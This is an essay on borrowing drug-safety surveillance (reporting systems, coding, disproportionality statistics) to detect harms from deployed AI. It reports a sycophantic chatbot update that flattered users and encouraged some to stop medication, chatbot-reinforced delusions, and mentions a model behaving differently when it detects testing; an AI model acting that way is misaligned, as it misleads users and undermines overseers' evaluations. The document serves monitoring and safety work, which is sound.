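# Drug and medical-device safety surveillance as a model for finding unforeseen harms from deployed AI

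## Why some harms appear only after release, and how drug regulators look for them

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines in use to detect, assess and prevent adverse effects. It exists because trials before approval are too small and selective to reveal all of a medicine's effects. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency therefore keep gathering evidence for as long as a medicine is on the market, and makers of medical devices are subject to similar rules. Since about 2021, researchers have proposed monitoring artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, since its developers also test products on a limited scale before releasing them to far more people. Whether the methods would work for AI depends on their details.

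### What a clean trial leaves open

Suppose that 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them suffers liver failure. How common could liver failure still be? If the true rate is p, and one patient's outcome tells nothing about another's, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 patients that comes to 0.999^3000, or about 0.05. So a drug that destroys the liver of one patient in a thousand would still get through such a trial without a single case about one time in twenty, and a clean result cannot exclude, at the usual 95% level of confidence, any rate lower than that. Statisticians call the general form the rule of three: zero events in n patients puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at roughly 3/n. (The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.)

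The figure of 3,000 is realistic, because studies during a drug's development generally have no more participants than that, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). If two million people then take the drug, a rate at the bound of 1 in 1,000 would mean 2,000 cases of liver failure, even though the trials found none. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 patients.

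Even this overstates what the trial can detect, because it assumes a harm so distinctive that a single case would raise the alarm. Many drug harms are illnesses that also occur in people who never took the drug, at a frequency called the background rate. Suppose 1% of comparable people have a heart attack in a given year and the drug raises this to 1.1%. Among 3,000 patients, one would expect 33 heart attacks instead of 30, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, since the count varies by five or six from one such group to the next. Among two million users, the same increase means 2,000 extra heart attacks a year.

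Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations with a chatbot, all representative of real use, and finds no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3 in 10,000, which allows for up to 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true number may be zero, but the test is too small to distinguish zero from 300,000. To lower the upper bound to 1,000 failures in a billion conversations, the developer would need three million test conversations without a failure.

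A software company can run three million test conversations. Automated conversations are easier to produce than trial patients are to recruit, so sample size is a smaller obstacle for AI than for drugs. Someone or something still has to grade the conversations, and a grader mostly finds the failures it was instructed to look for. Making the conversations representative of real use is harder than running enough of them.

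### Tests that do not resemble use

The rule of three holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the cases that come up in later use. Drug trials routinely break this condition because they tend to leave out the very young, the very old, and patients who have other illnesses or take other drugs, as Balendran and colleagues point out. The people a drug harms often come from these groups.

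The same authors find that medical AI does not meet this condition. Many FDA-authorised AI devices lack validation at more than one site, and even more lack a prospective evaluation, which follows a tool in live use instead of running it on stored data. Tests on stored data also leave out the people who use the tool and the patients it affects. Researchers studying an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand had to look at how nurses made decisions with its predictions and what happened to patients, neither of which a test on archived images could have shown.

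That evidence concerns hospital tools. For general chatbots and agents, the case rests more on reasoning about how people use them, though the reasoning is fairly strong. People use them for purposes that developers did not list. They return to the same conversation for weeks, or connect the model to software that was never part of the tests, and the provider may change the model or its instructions after testing ends. If a model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in it, running more tests will not help. Test conversations may also not be independent. A set of 10,000 often consists of variations on far fewer prompts, say 200. If all variations on a prompt succeed or fail together, the developer has only 200 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 1.5%.

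The present system grew out of the thalidomide disaster, which shows how unrepresentative testing can miss a serious harm. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. It left some 10,000 children with malformed limbs and other defects. The harm was far from rare among women who took it in the sensitive weeks of early pregnancy, so a modest trial in that population would have found it, but nobody had run one. Doctors who saw one or two strange births had no common office to report them to. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Hamburg and William McBride in Sydney separately linked the defects to thalidomide, and the drug came off the market. Countries then began to set up national centres for reports of suspected harm, and in 1968 ten of them started pooling their reports in a World Health Organization (WHO) programme.

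### The terms and the databases

A man takes a new painkiller and has a stroke the next day. The stroke is an adverse event, meaning a harmful occurrence after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. It is an adverse reaction only if the drug caused it, and regulators call it a suspected adverse reaction while the cause is uncertain. If his doctor writes to the regulator unprompted, the letter is a spontaneous report. If that report, alone or with others, suggests a new and possibly causal link strong enough to investigate, the regulator has a signal. The FDA warns users of its data that a report does not establish causation, since the event may stem from the illness being treated or from another drug. The same distinction applies to AI. A person who has a psychotic episode after weeks of talking to a chatbot has suffered an adverse event, but the chatbot's role in it, if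 any, is still an open question.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains the WHO programme's database, VigiBase, which held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to the profile *VigiBase*. The European Union's equivalent, EudraVigilance, held over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million separate cases, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). There are more reports than cases because each follow-up report on a case is counted again.

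On 11 March 2026 the US FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), to replace seven databases in which it had processed about six million reports a year. For drugs, the change is largely in name. Boldrick and Fitzgerald (2026), in *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction to the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System*, describe AEMS as the old drug database, the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), renamed and covering more products. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, counted 32,815,201 drug reports in AEMS on launch day, with more than two million arriving in a typical recent year.

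Vaccine reports still come in through the separate Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). Only their display has moved to AEMS, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*. Device reports have their own database, MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA's *MDR Data Files* lists 23,636,521 records through 2025 and over two million new ones a year. The FDA first planned to bring device reports into AEMS by the end of May 2026, but its *eMDR System Enhancements* page later set the date at 27 July. Most research on these systems uses the older names, FAERS and MAUDE.

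Adding these totals together would count some events more than once. VigiBase takes in reports from the national systems, and nearly a third of the reports in the American drug database come from abroad. In MAUDE, a single event can produce four records if the hospital, the distributor, the manufacturer and a volunteer all report it.

### From a report to a decision

Between the arrival of a report and a change to a product lie six steps.

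1. Collect. Patients and health professionals may report, and manufacturers must. Consumers and professionals each account for about half of the American drug reports, though AEMS files the manufacturers' reports under "professionals".
2. Code. Staff translate each story into standard terms, so that "threw up" and "was sick" count as the same event. The FDA uses the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), an international vocabulary, for its drug reports.
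3. Screen. Analysts look for signals, partly by reading cases and partly by disproportionality analysis, a statistical screen for pairs of product and event that occur together in reports more often than the rest of the database predicts.
4. Measure. A rate needs an exposure denominator, the amount of use by which to divide the harms, and reports do not contain one. The arthritis drug Humira heads Lakhan's list with 662,612 reports, which may mean little more than that many people have taken it for many years. Analysts have to turn to other data, such as the health records of a defined population.
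5. Assess cause. Investigators ask whether the harm stopped when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it came back when the patient resumed it (rechallenge). They consider other drugs and illnesses, then grade the link on a scale that runs from "certain" to "unlikely", with two further grades for cases that lack the information.
6. Act. The regulator or the company adds a warning, restricts who may take the product, or withdraws it.

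In practice, regulators don't always follow this order, and a frightening enough cluster of cases can lead them to act before anyone knows the rate. Still, the early steps eliminate many leads. The EudraVigilance database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025. The agency's staff routinely screened the database and other sources, such as the scientific literature, and reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The European committee that judges drug safety assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the agency's staff and 27 from member states. That is about one confirmed signal for every 36 potential signals the agency's staff reviewed. Anyone planning such a system for AI should expect most of its work to go into leads that are not confirmed.

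### Proposals to carry the procedure over to AI

In 2021 the physician and informatics researcher Peter Embi proposed the name "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. Three years later Balendran and colleagues developed the analogy with drug safety surveillance into five practices.

Evaluation would continue after approval, on data from later dates, other institutions and other clinical settings, with periodic updates like those that drug companies file. Patients and staff, as well as developers, could submit case reports that record the version of the system and the circumstances of the error. Automatic logs already exist, but they often lack the clinical context needed to reproduce the error. Hospitals would describe their data and models in a common vocabulary. Investigators would assess cause by reproducing the failure and then removing or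 changing one component at a time. Each system would carry a document that lists its known harms by seriousness and frequency, as a drug's leaflet does.

The five practices leave out one of the six steps, which is screening a large body of reports for combinations that nobody expected. The frequency table also requires a count of uses. A hospital that runs every scan through one system has that count. The authors hope their ideas will be useful beyond healthcare, but they do not say where the count would come from for a product that people use at home for any purpose.

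*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, applies the proposal for hospitals to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Its chapter on adverse event reporting builds on an earlier recommendation by the US National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which some of the same people wrote. The chapter deals mainly with who should report what to whom, and presents reporting as a complement to randomised trials and large-scale studies.

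Bommasani and colleagues see the chief benefit of a reporting scheme as letting regulators learn of harms without having to name them in advance. Yet they also advise starting with narrow criteria and a tightly defined set of harms, because schemes in other fields have taken in so much that the useful reports were lost among the rest. These aims are compatible if the criteria specify the outcome but not the cause. For example, "a death in which an AI system may have played a part" is a narrow criterion, but it covers a death that comes about in a way nobody imagined. It doesn't cover new kinds of damage, such as a gradual loss of skill or dependence on the chatbot itself, unless someone thought to list them. Bommasani and colleagues rely on regular review of the submissions to widen the criteria over time, which can work only if people can send in reports that don't fit the criteria and somebody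 keeps them.

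## Collecting reports of harm and coding them so that they can be counted

Drug regulators accept reports of suspected harm from almost anyone, including patients' relatives and lawyers. People can write to the FDA or to the manufacturer, which must forward what it receives. A report qualifies as a case only if it includes a harmful event, a suspected product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) contains the current wording of these requirements, which took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. The FDA published the same international text in the United States that month as *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026).

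"Identifiable" means only that the person exists, so an age group, a sex or a set of initials is enough for the patient, and the reporter may stay anonymous. A username alone is not enough, because there may be no real person behind it. A statement that a dozen patients had seizures is also not enough until someone has found out about each patient. The reporter doesn't have to give an opinion about cause, because regulators treat every spontaneous report as a suspicion that the drug was responsible.

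Staff keep the reporter's own words and write a chronological narrative of the illness. The company must ask for any missing information, starting with cases in which the harm is serious and not listed in the drug's leaflet. It must also report those cases to the regulator within 15 days.

The guideline requires a company to regularly screen the websites, apps and chat rooms it runs for accounts of harm. The 15 days begin when a sufficiently complete account appears there, whether or not an employee has read it. The company need not search other people's platforms, but it must deal with any account of harm that an employee happens to see on one. An AI company likewise runs the chatbot it sells, and people describe their health and troubles to it. Under a similar rule, the company would have to search its own chatbot conversations for accounts of harm instead of waiting for users to find a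 complaint form.

### How many harms go unreported

Manufacturers can report only the harms they have been told about. According to the FDA, American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that involve medical devices, but patients and doctors don't have to report anything. So even manufacturers' mandatory reports depend on people coming forward, which most don't do.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) covers 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study found drug reactions by an intensive method, such as close monitoring of hospital patients, and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. In general practice, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones. In the hospital studies that looked at serious reactions separately, the median for those reactions was 95%.

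Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives only a rough estimate of the true number of reactions. If 6 reactions in 100 are reported, the true number is about 17 times the number of reports. But the middle half of the estimates put the share of reactions that go unreported between 82% and 98%, which gives a multiplier between about 6 and 50. Thirty reports could therefore mean from 170 to 1,500 cases.

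More recent figures are scattered. Germany has no current estimate, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin detaches in sheets. Of 674 episodes over six years, 4% were reported to the national programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. A hospital that studies such reactions probably reports more of them than a whole country does, but the gap still shows that an average reporting rate is a poor guide to the rate for any one harm.

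In Ghana, reporting of adverse drug reactions rose from 13 to 126 reports per million people between 2012 and 2018 (Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues, 2023, *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*). A 2009 review found that whether health professionals report depends strongly on their knowledge and attitudes, which is a reason to train them. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) describes this finding and set out to update the review. Publicity also increases reporting, an effect regulators call "stimulated reporting". This makes the numbers harder to interpret, since a news story can double the reports of a harm that has not become more common.

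Reporting rates can be much higher where a harm is easy to recognise. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the American aviation authority. A bird strike is easy to recognise because it leaves a dent. Most chatbot harms are more like drug reactions, because the person affected may not notice the harm or may not connect it with the product. People who do notice tend to complain to whoever they dealt with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim also cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. For AI, the user has often dealt directly with a business that built an app on someone else's model.

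### Duplicates and the dictionary

A patient and her doctor may both report the same rash, two doctors may report it, or one doctor may report it to both the company and the regulator. If the case appears in a journal, every company whose drug the article names as a possible cause may report it again. Three copies of one case can look like a cluster, so staff search for reports that agree on details such as age, sex, drug and date. They can't require an exact match, because two people rarely describe the same illness identically.

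The next task is to code the reports using MedDRA, a dictionary with five levels. A patient's phrase such as "feeling queasy" is at the lowest level, under the preferred term "nausea". The levels above that are "nausea and vomiting symptoms", "gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", and "gastrointestinal disorders". Each preferred term describes a single medical concept, and Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, shows preferred terms in its public database.

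Coders still have to use judgement when they choose a term from the dictionary. Suppose three patients come to believe that their neighbours are poisoning them. If one coder enters "delusion", another "paranoia" and a third "psychotic disorder", the same problem is counted as three different ones. Analysts can count by a broader category that includes all three terms, but it will also include many unrelated cases, which may hide an unusual harm.

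### Why an AI company with complete logs still needs reports

Unlike a drug company, an AI provider (the company that develops a model and places it on the market) can often observe its product in use, because it keeps usage logs of conversations and of the actions that AI agents take. Automated classifiers can scan these logs at a scale no reporting system could match, but they still miss a good deal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services, which found that people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents (Yan and colleagues, 2025).

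Engineers build monitors to catch production incidents, which are failures of a running service, such as outages. Monitors probably catch a smaller share of harms to people. A log also ends when the user closes the window. It may show that a chatbot advised a man to stop taking his medication, but not that he did so and was in hospital a month later. His sister may know this but have no account with the provider.

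Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six of the developers clearly described a channel for reporting problems, and eight offered bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults. The survey did not cover internal practice, so some of the other five may have a reporting channel that they left out of their frameworks.

### Three ways of collecting reports about AI

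Public incident databases are the most visible collectors of reports of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gathers news reports automatically. Their entries are mostly news events, which can involve any AI system. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an entry about New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software. The entry records misuse by the police but contains little about how the software behaves. Counting such entries shows what has reached the press. Wei and Heim add that the databases often lack details that engineers could learn from, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than industry or government.

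In flaw disclosure, a practice from computer security, an outside researcher finds a fault and reports it to the developer, who fixes it. Longpre and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2025, with a worksheet for the report and a sample workflow. Dai and colleagues consider flaw disclosure useful but incomplete, because a developer usually handles each flaw on its own. That works for a security hole, which a patch can close, but a single transcript cannot show how strongly a model tends to flatter people. A flaw also need not have harmed anyone, so a disclosure scheme may attract reports from researchers but none from people like the man's sister.

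Dai and colleagues propose a third arrangement, aggregated individual reporting, which is closest to drug safety. It has three components:

1. *Individual reporting.* People affected by one particular AI system report their own experiences with it.
2. *Aggregation for evaluation.* Someone combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves.
3. *Evaluation-conditional action.* Certain patterns in the reports lead the organisation in charge to do something.

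A comparison of two American systems shows why the second component matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must answer it. Academics have found worrying trends in the combined complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from these findings. Staff who monitor the vaccine database VAERS look for events that are reported unusually often, and they have found real side effects that way. Aggregation can still be too crude. Doctors first noticed heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination as a general problem, and only later analysis showed that it mainly affected younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that dividing the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this sooner.

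The choice of who runs the scheme affects what they can learn and what they can do about it. A first-party administrator is the provider, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT. It knows when each update went out, can check a report against its logs and can withdraw a faulty version. It can also ignore the results or keep them private. A second-party administrator is an organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital that collects its doctors' reports on an AI system that writes up appointments. It can't repair the model, but it can change how its staff use it and press the vendor for a correction. A third party, such as a government agency or a charity, sees little beyond the reports, though it can publish them or go to court. Charities also run out of money, and several projects of this kind have closed.

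No single arrangement for collecting reports fits every case. An AI provider is the only party that can act within hours, but it also has the most to lose from a long list of harms. The drug system handles the same conflict by letting people report to either the company or the regulator, and by requiring the company to pass its reports to the regulator. An AI scheme could do the same, but it would receive more duplicate reports.

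No full public reporting scheme for AI is in mainstream use, so any account of its weaknesses is partly guesswork. Dai and colleagues expect some users to flood a scheme with hostile reports, as happens with online reviews, and others not to know it exists. They also note that groups of people report at different rates. Drug reporting has all of these problems too, and regulators have learned to use the reports anyway.

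### Design choices

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries and described their design as seven choices: the system's purpose, who reports to whom, the type of incident (safety, rights or security), how close to harm an event must come to be reported, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report.

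The purpose of a reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. A system can help people learn from failures or hold somebody responsible for them, but few do both well, because people don't volunteer evidence that could lead to a fine. American aviation separates the two by having pilots and other staff report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation authority may not use the reports to punish people. The programme has received over two million reports since 1975.

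When American railways copied the programme, also with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim suspect that an AI programme would also struggle to get companies to join. AI developers compete hard and guard their data, their staff have almost no unions to negotiate protections, and the harms are spread over every industry. These obstacles mainly affect reports from companies and their employees. Users don't risk a fine by reporting a chatbot, so anonymity matters less to most of them than a form they can find. Anonymity matters more if the report has to include a conversation about their mental health.

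Compulsory reporting does not rely on goodwill, but its success depends on the exact wording of the rule. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then failed to report thefts even when the encryption key was also stolen. When states began requiring reports of these thefts, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule for AI that covered harm "caused by" a model would encourage similar underreporting, since a provider could nearly always point to some other cause. Drug law avoids this problem by requiring reports of harm that a drug is only suspected of causing.

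Reports can also cover near misses, failures that could have caused harm but did not. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and under 1% did major harm, so a system limited to serious injuries would have missed nearly all of these incidents. Some countries require a report when a pharmacist catches the wrong drug before the patient takes it, and the guideline then waives its usual requirement for an identifiable patient.

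AI has too many near misses for that approach to work unchanged. Any wrong answer that a user sensibly ignored might count as one. A workable rule would have to specify a severe possible outcome, as in "advice that could have killed someone who followed it". Providers could find most of these cases in their logs and reserve the reporting form for harms that the logs don't show.

### What an AI report has to record

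A drug report identifies the product by its name, dose and batch number. The batch number matters because one batch may be contaminated while the rest are sound. AI products also change while keeping the same name. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI quietly updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users found that it had become sycophantic. It praised and agreed with almost anything, and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. The company had withdrawn the update by 29 April. A report that identifies the product only as "GPT-4o, spring 2025" could refer to the model before, during or after that episode.

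The same version of a model can behave cautiously in one app and recklessly in another, because its behaviour also depends on how the deployer, the party that uses the AI system in its work, sets it up. The deployer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The deployer may also connect tools, such as a search engine or access to a company's files.

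| In a drug report | In an AI report | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug name | Product and model name | User knows the product, deployer the model |
| Batch number | Exact model version, with date and time | Provider |
| Dose and duration | Hours and weeks of use, and whether the product remembered earlier conversations | Provider, roughly the user |
| Form of the drug | System prompt, safety filters and settings | Deployer |
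| Other drugs taken | Tools, connected software and other AI systems | Deployer |
| Patient's other illnesses and treatments | The same, where the harm is to health | User or family |
| Clinical narrative | Transcript or record of the agent's actions, and what happened afterwards | Provider for the transcript, user or family for the rest |

No single person can complete this table. A report button inside the product could attach the version, settings and transcript automatically, with the user's consent. Relatives and doctors need a different, shorter form that triggers a search for the remaining details. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose partly meets these needs. It has fields for the model version, the system's autonomy and its connected tools, and it lets reporters mark dates and numbers of people harmed as known, estimated or unknown. A shared number links the first report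 to later ones, so that missing details can be added.

The transcript is the one part of an AI report that could be far better than its equivalent in a drug report. A doctor has to rely on what a patient remembers taking, but someone investigating harm from an AI could read the whole conversation, if the provider has kept it and the user agrees. Removing the user's name does not make the transcript anonymous, because people tell chatbots things that identify them.

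### Codes, and what counts as one incident

AI has many classification schemes but no equivalent of MedDRA. One scheme sorts incidents by technical cause, and another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts them by harm. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology has one scheme for causes and another that divides risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database includes several of these schemes but has not applied any of them to all its entries.

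Sidhu and colleagues see some value in this variety because the schemes answer different questions. But counting requires applying at least one scheme to every report. Otherwise, a rise in "psychological harm" may mean only that someone has labelled more of the entries. Schemes based on technology also become outdated quickly. One written before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

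MedDRA could already supply some of the codes. It has a branch for psychiatric disorders, so a delusion in a chatbot user can carry the same code as a delusion in someone taking a steroid, which would let analysts compare the two. But it has no terms for the AI system's behavior. Drug reports don't need them, because a drug doesn't behave differently from one patient to the next in the way a chatbot does. An AI report needs two codes, one for what the system did ("agreed with a false belief", "deleted files without permission") and one for what happened to the person or their property. Neither code should include the cause, because nobody knows it when the report arrives, and using a code such as "user error" would mean recording a conclusion before anyone had investigated.

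It is also hard to decide how many incidents to count when one fault affects many users. Suppose an update gives a scheduling agent a fault that deletes calendars at 1,000 businesses. Forty of them report it, and at ten of the forty both the manager and an employee send a report. The database could count one incident for the fault, 40 for the businesses that reported it, 50 for the reports, or 1,000 for the businesses affected. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, and definitions of an AI incident do not resolve it.

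If a contaminated batch poisons forty patients, drug regulators record forty cases and link them by batch number. Staff could treat the scheduling fault the same way, merging duplicates among the fifty reports to leave forty cases and linking them all to one fault. The number of cases is a minimum measure of the damage, and the number of faults shows how much there is to repair. The 960 businesses that did not report appear in neither figure, and only the provider's logs could reveal them. The method does not help with a harm spread so thinly that no identifiable person has suffered it, such as a slight loss of trust in everything people read online.

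### Chatbot-linked delusions

In 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in an editorial that chatbots could feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued for this without having any cases. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially on its main Reddit forum. Dai and colleagues, who describe the increase, point out that anyone following the posts could have seen it almost as it happened. The increase showed a new kind of use, which is not in itself a harm.

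The first widely noticed accounts of harm came in the spring of 2025, around the time of the sycophantic April update. People on Reddit described partners and relatives who, after long conversations with ChatGPT, believed they had a spiritual mission or had discovered hidden truths. *Rolling Stone* reported on these accounts in May, and the *New York Times* published a longer investigation on 13 June. Many of the cases had been going on for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. OpenAI took about a week to withdraw the update, but it had no comparable way to stop the delusions.

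Dai and colleagues suggest that the response was also slower because of where the complaints appeared. On Twitter, likes and reposts had in effect counted the complaints about sycophancy, whereas Reddit threads and magazine articles presented one story at a time. The platform may have mattered, but comparing two episodes cannot separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty. Dai and colleagues also mention this difficulty, and it seems enough to explain most of the delay.

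In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence, and in October it published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania. Late in the year, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, published a detailed clinical report on a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. They read her chat logs and found that the chatbot had encouraged the belief. They also noted that she was taking a prescription stimulant and had hardly slept, either of which can contribute to psychosis.

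The Reddit posts fall just short of the four criteria for a drug report. They named a product and a harm, and a phrase such as "my husband" is enough to identify a patient. But the reporter was identified only by a username, and the account was often second-hand. In drug safety, that makes a case incomplete, and someone has to ask for the missing facts: the person's age, other drugs and earlier illnesses, the dates of use and the transcript. In the spring of 2025 no one had that job, so it was left to journalists.

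## Screening reports for unexpected combinations of product and harm

Suppose somebody had held that job in the spring of 2025 and had gathered reports about every chatbot into one database. A large number of reports of delusions for ChatGPT would have proved little, because popular products, like the drug Humira, attract more reports of every kind. Disproportionality analysis accounts for this by comparing the share of each product's reports that describe a particular harm. If delusions make up a much larger share of reports for one chatbot than for the others, someone should read those reports.

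### The calculation

Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about AI models. Model A accounts for 500 of them, and 20 of those describe reinforced delusions, in which the model encouraged a user's false belief. Of the 9,500 reports about other models, 95 describe reinforced delusions.

| Invented example | Reinforced delusions | Any other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 20 | b = 480 | 500 |
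| All other models | c = 95 | d = 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of model A's reports that describe the harm, divided by the same share for all other models:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (20/500) / (95/9,500) = 4% / 1% = 4.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (20/480) / (95/9,405) = 4.1

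The two measures give similar values when the harm makes up a small share of the reports. Both are standard, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024).

An analyst can also work out how many reports of delusions model A would have if its share were the same as the whole database's. Delusions make up 1.15% of all reports, and 1.15% of 500 is 5.75. This is the expected count, E = (a + b)(a + c)/N, where N is the total number of reports. The observed count of 20 is 3.5 times as high. (This ratio is lower than the PRR because the 1.15% includes model A's own reports.)

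The chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the difference. It takes the gap between the observed and expected count in each of the four cells, squares it, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results. Here the sum is 37.6, and chance alone would produce a sum above 3.84 only one time in twenty. Many analysts apply Yates's continuity correction, which accounts for reports coming in whole numbers and lowers the sum to 35.0.

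A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more directly. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) gives the usual approximation for the ROR as exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]. For model A, the interval runs from 2.5 to 6.7. The 1/a term makes up about four-fifths of the sum under the square root, so the count of 20 reports limits the precision far more than the size of the database does.

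A PRR of 4.0 does not mean that model A is four times as likely to reinforce a delusion. Suppose 250 of its other 480 reports were complaints about a billing fault. If the company had fixed the fault before anyone complained, model A would have 20 reports of delusions out of 250, and its PRR would be 8.0, although it had harmed the same people. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore call a combination that meets the screening criteria a "signal of disproportionate reporting". It becomes a signal in the full sense only after someone checks that the link is new and that the individual reports support it.

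### Why a single report should count for little

About 1% of the reports in the invented database describe reinforced delusions, so an obscure model with only one report has an expected count of about 0.01. If that report describes a reinforced delusion, the observed count is 100 times the expected one. A list sorted by this ratio would rank the obscure model far above model A because of a single report. Large databases contain many such pairs of product and harm.

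Tan and colleagues use the same numbers, one report against 0.01 expected, to explain the Bayesian remedy. It starts with a prior, an assumption about which ratios are plausible before anyone has looked at the pair in question, and updates it with the reports. Their simple prior has an average ratio of 1 and has the same effect as adding half a report to both the observed and the expected count. This pulls the ratios towards 1, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. The obscure model's ratio drops from 100 to 1.5/0.51, or 2.9, while Model A's drops only from 3.5 to 20.5/6.25, or 3.3, because half a report adds little to 20.

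The information component (IC) puts the ratio on a logarithmic scale:

IC = log2[(a + 0.5)/(E + 0.5)] = log2(20.5/6.25) = 1.7

An IC of zero means there are as many reports as expected, and each one-point increase means twice as many. The lower end of its 95% interval is roughly IC − 3.3(a + 0.5)^(−1/2) − 2(a + 0.5)^(−3/2), which is 0.96 for model A and −2.2 for the obscure model, so only model A stands out. *Signals of interstitial lung disease with novel antineoplastic agents in ovarian cancer* gives this formula and the others.

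The empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) uses a prior estimated from the database itself. The method that computes it, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, treats each pair's count as a Poisson variable with mean λE, where λ is the pair's true ratio. It assumes that the λs come from a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for the many pairs with ratios near 1 and one for the few with a strong association. The program estimates the mixture's five parameters from all the pairs at once. Bayes's theorem then gives a distribution of plausible λs for each pair, and the EBGM is the geometric mean of that distribution, the exponential of the average of ln(λ).

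The invented example has no true EBGM because the prior cannot be estimated from a single two-by-two table. Using the simple prior instead would give a value of 3.2, and the lower end of its 90% interval, known as EB05, would be 2.2.

Because of shrinkage, the Bayesian measures raise fewer false alarms when reports are scarce but tend to detect real problems later, as *Analysis of ocular adverse events associated with SNRIs* notes.

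### Thresholds

Stephen Evans and colleagues introduced the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) to drug safety in 2001, along with a three-part rule that is still commonly used. The other measures have their own conventions.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Model A (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4, at least 3 cases | 4.0, 35.0 with Yates's correction, 20 cases |
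| ROR | Lower end of 95% interval above 1, at least 3 or 5 cases | 2.5, 20 cases |
| IC | Lower end of 95% interval above 0 | 0.96 |
| EBGM | EB05 at least 2 | About 2.2, with the simple prior |

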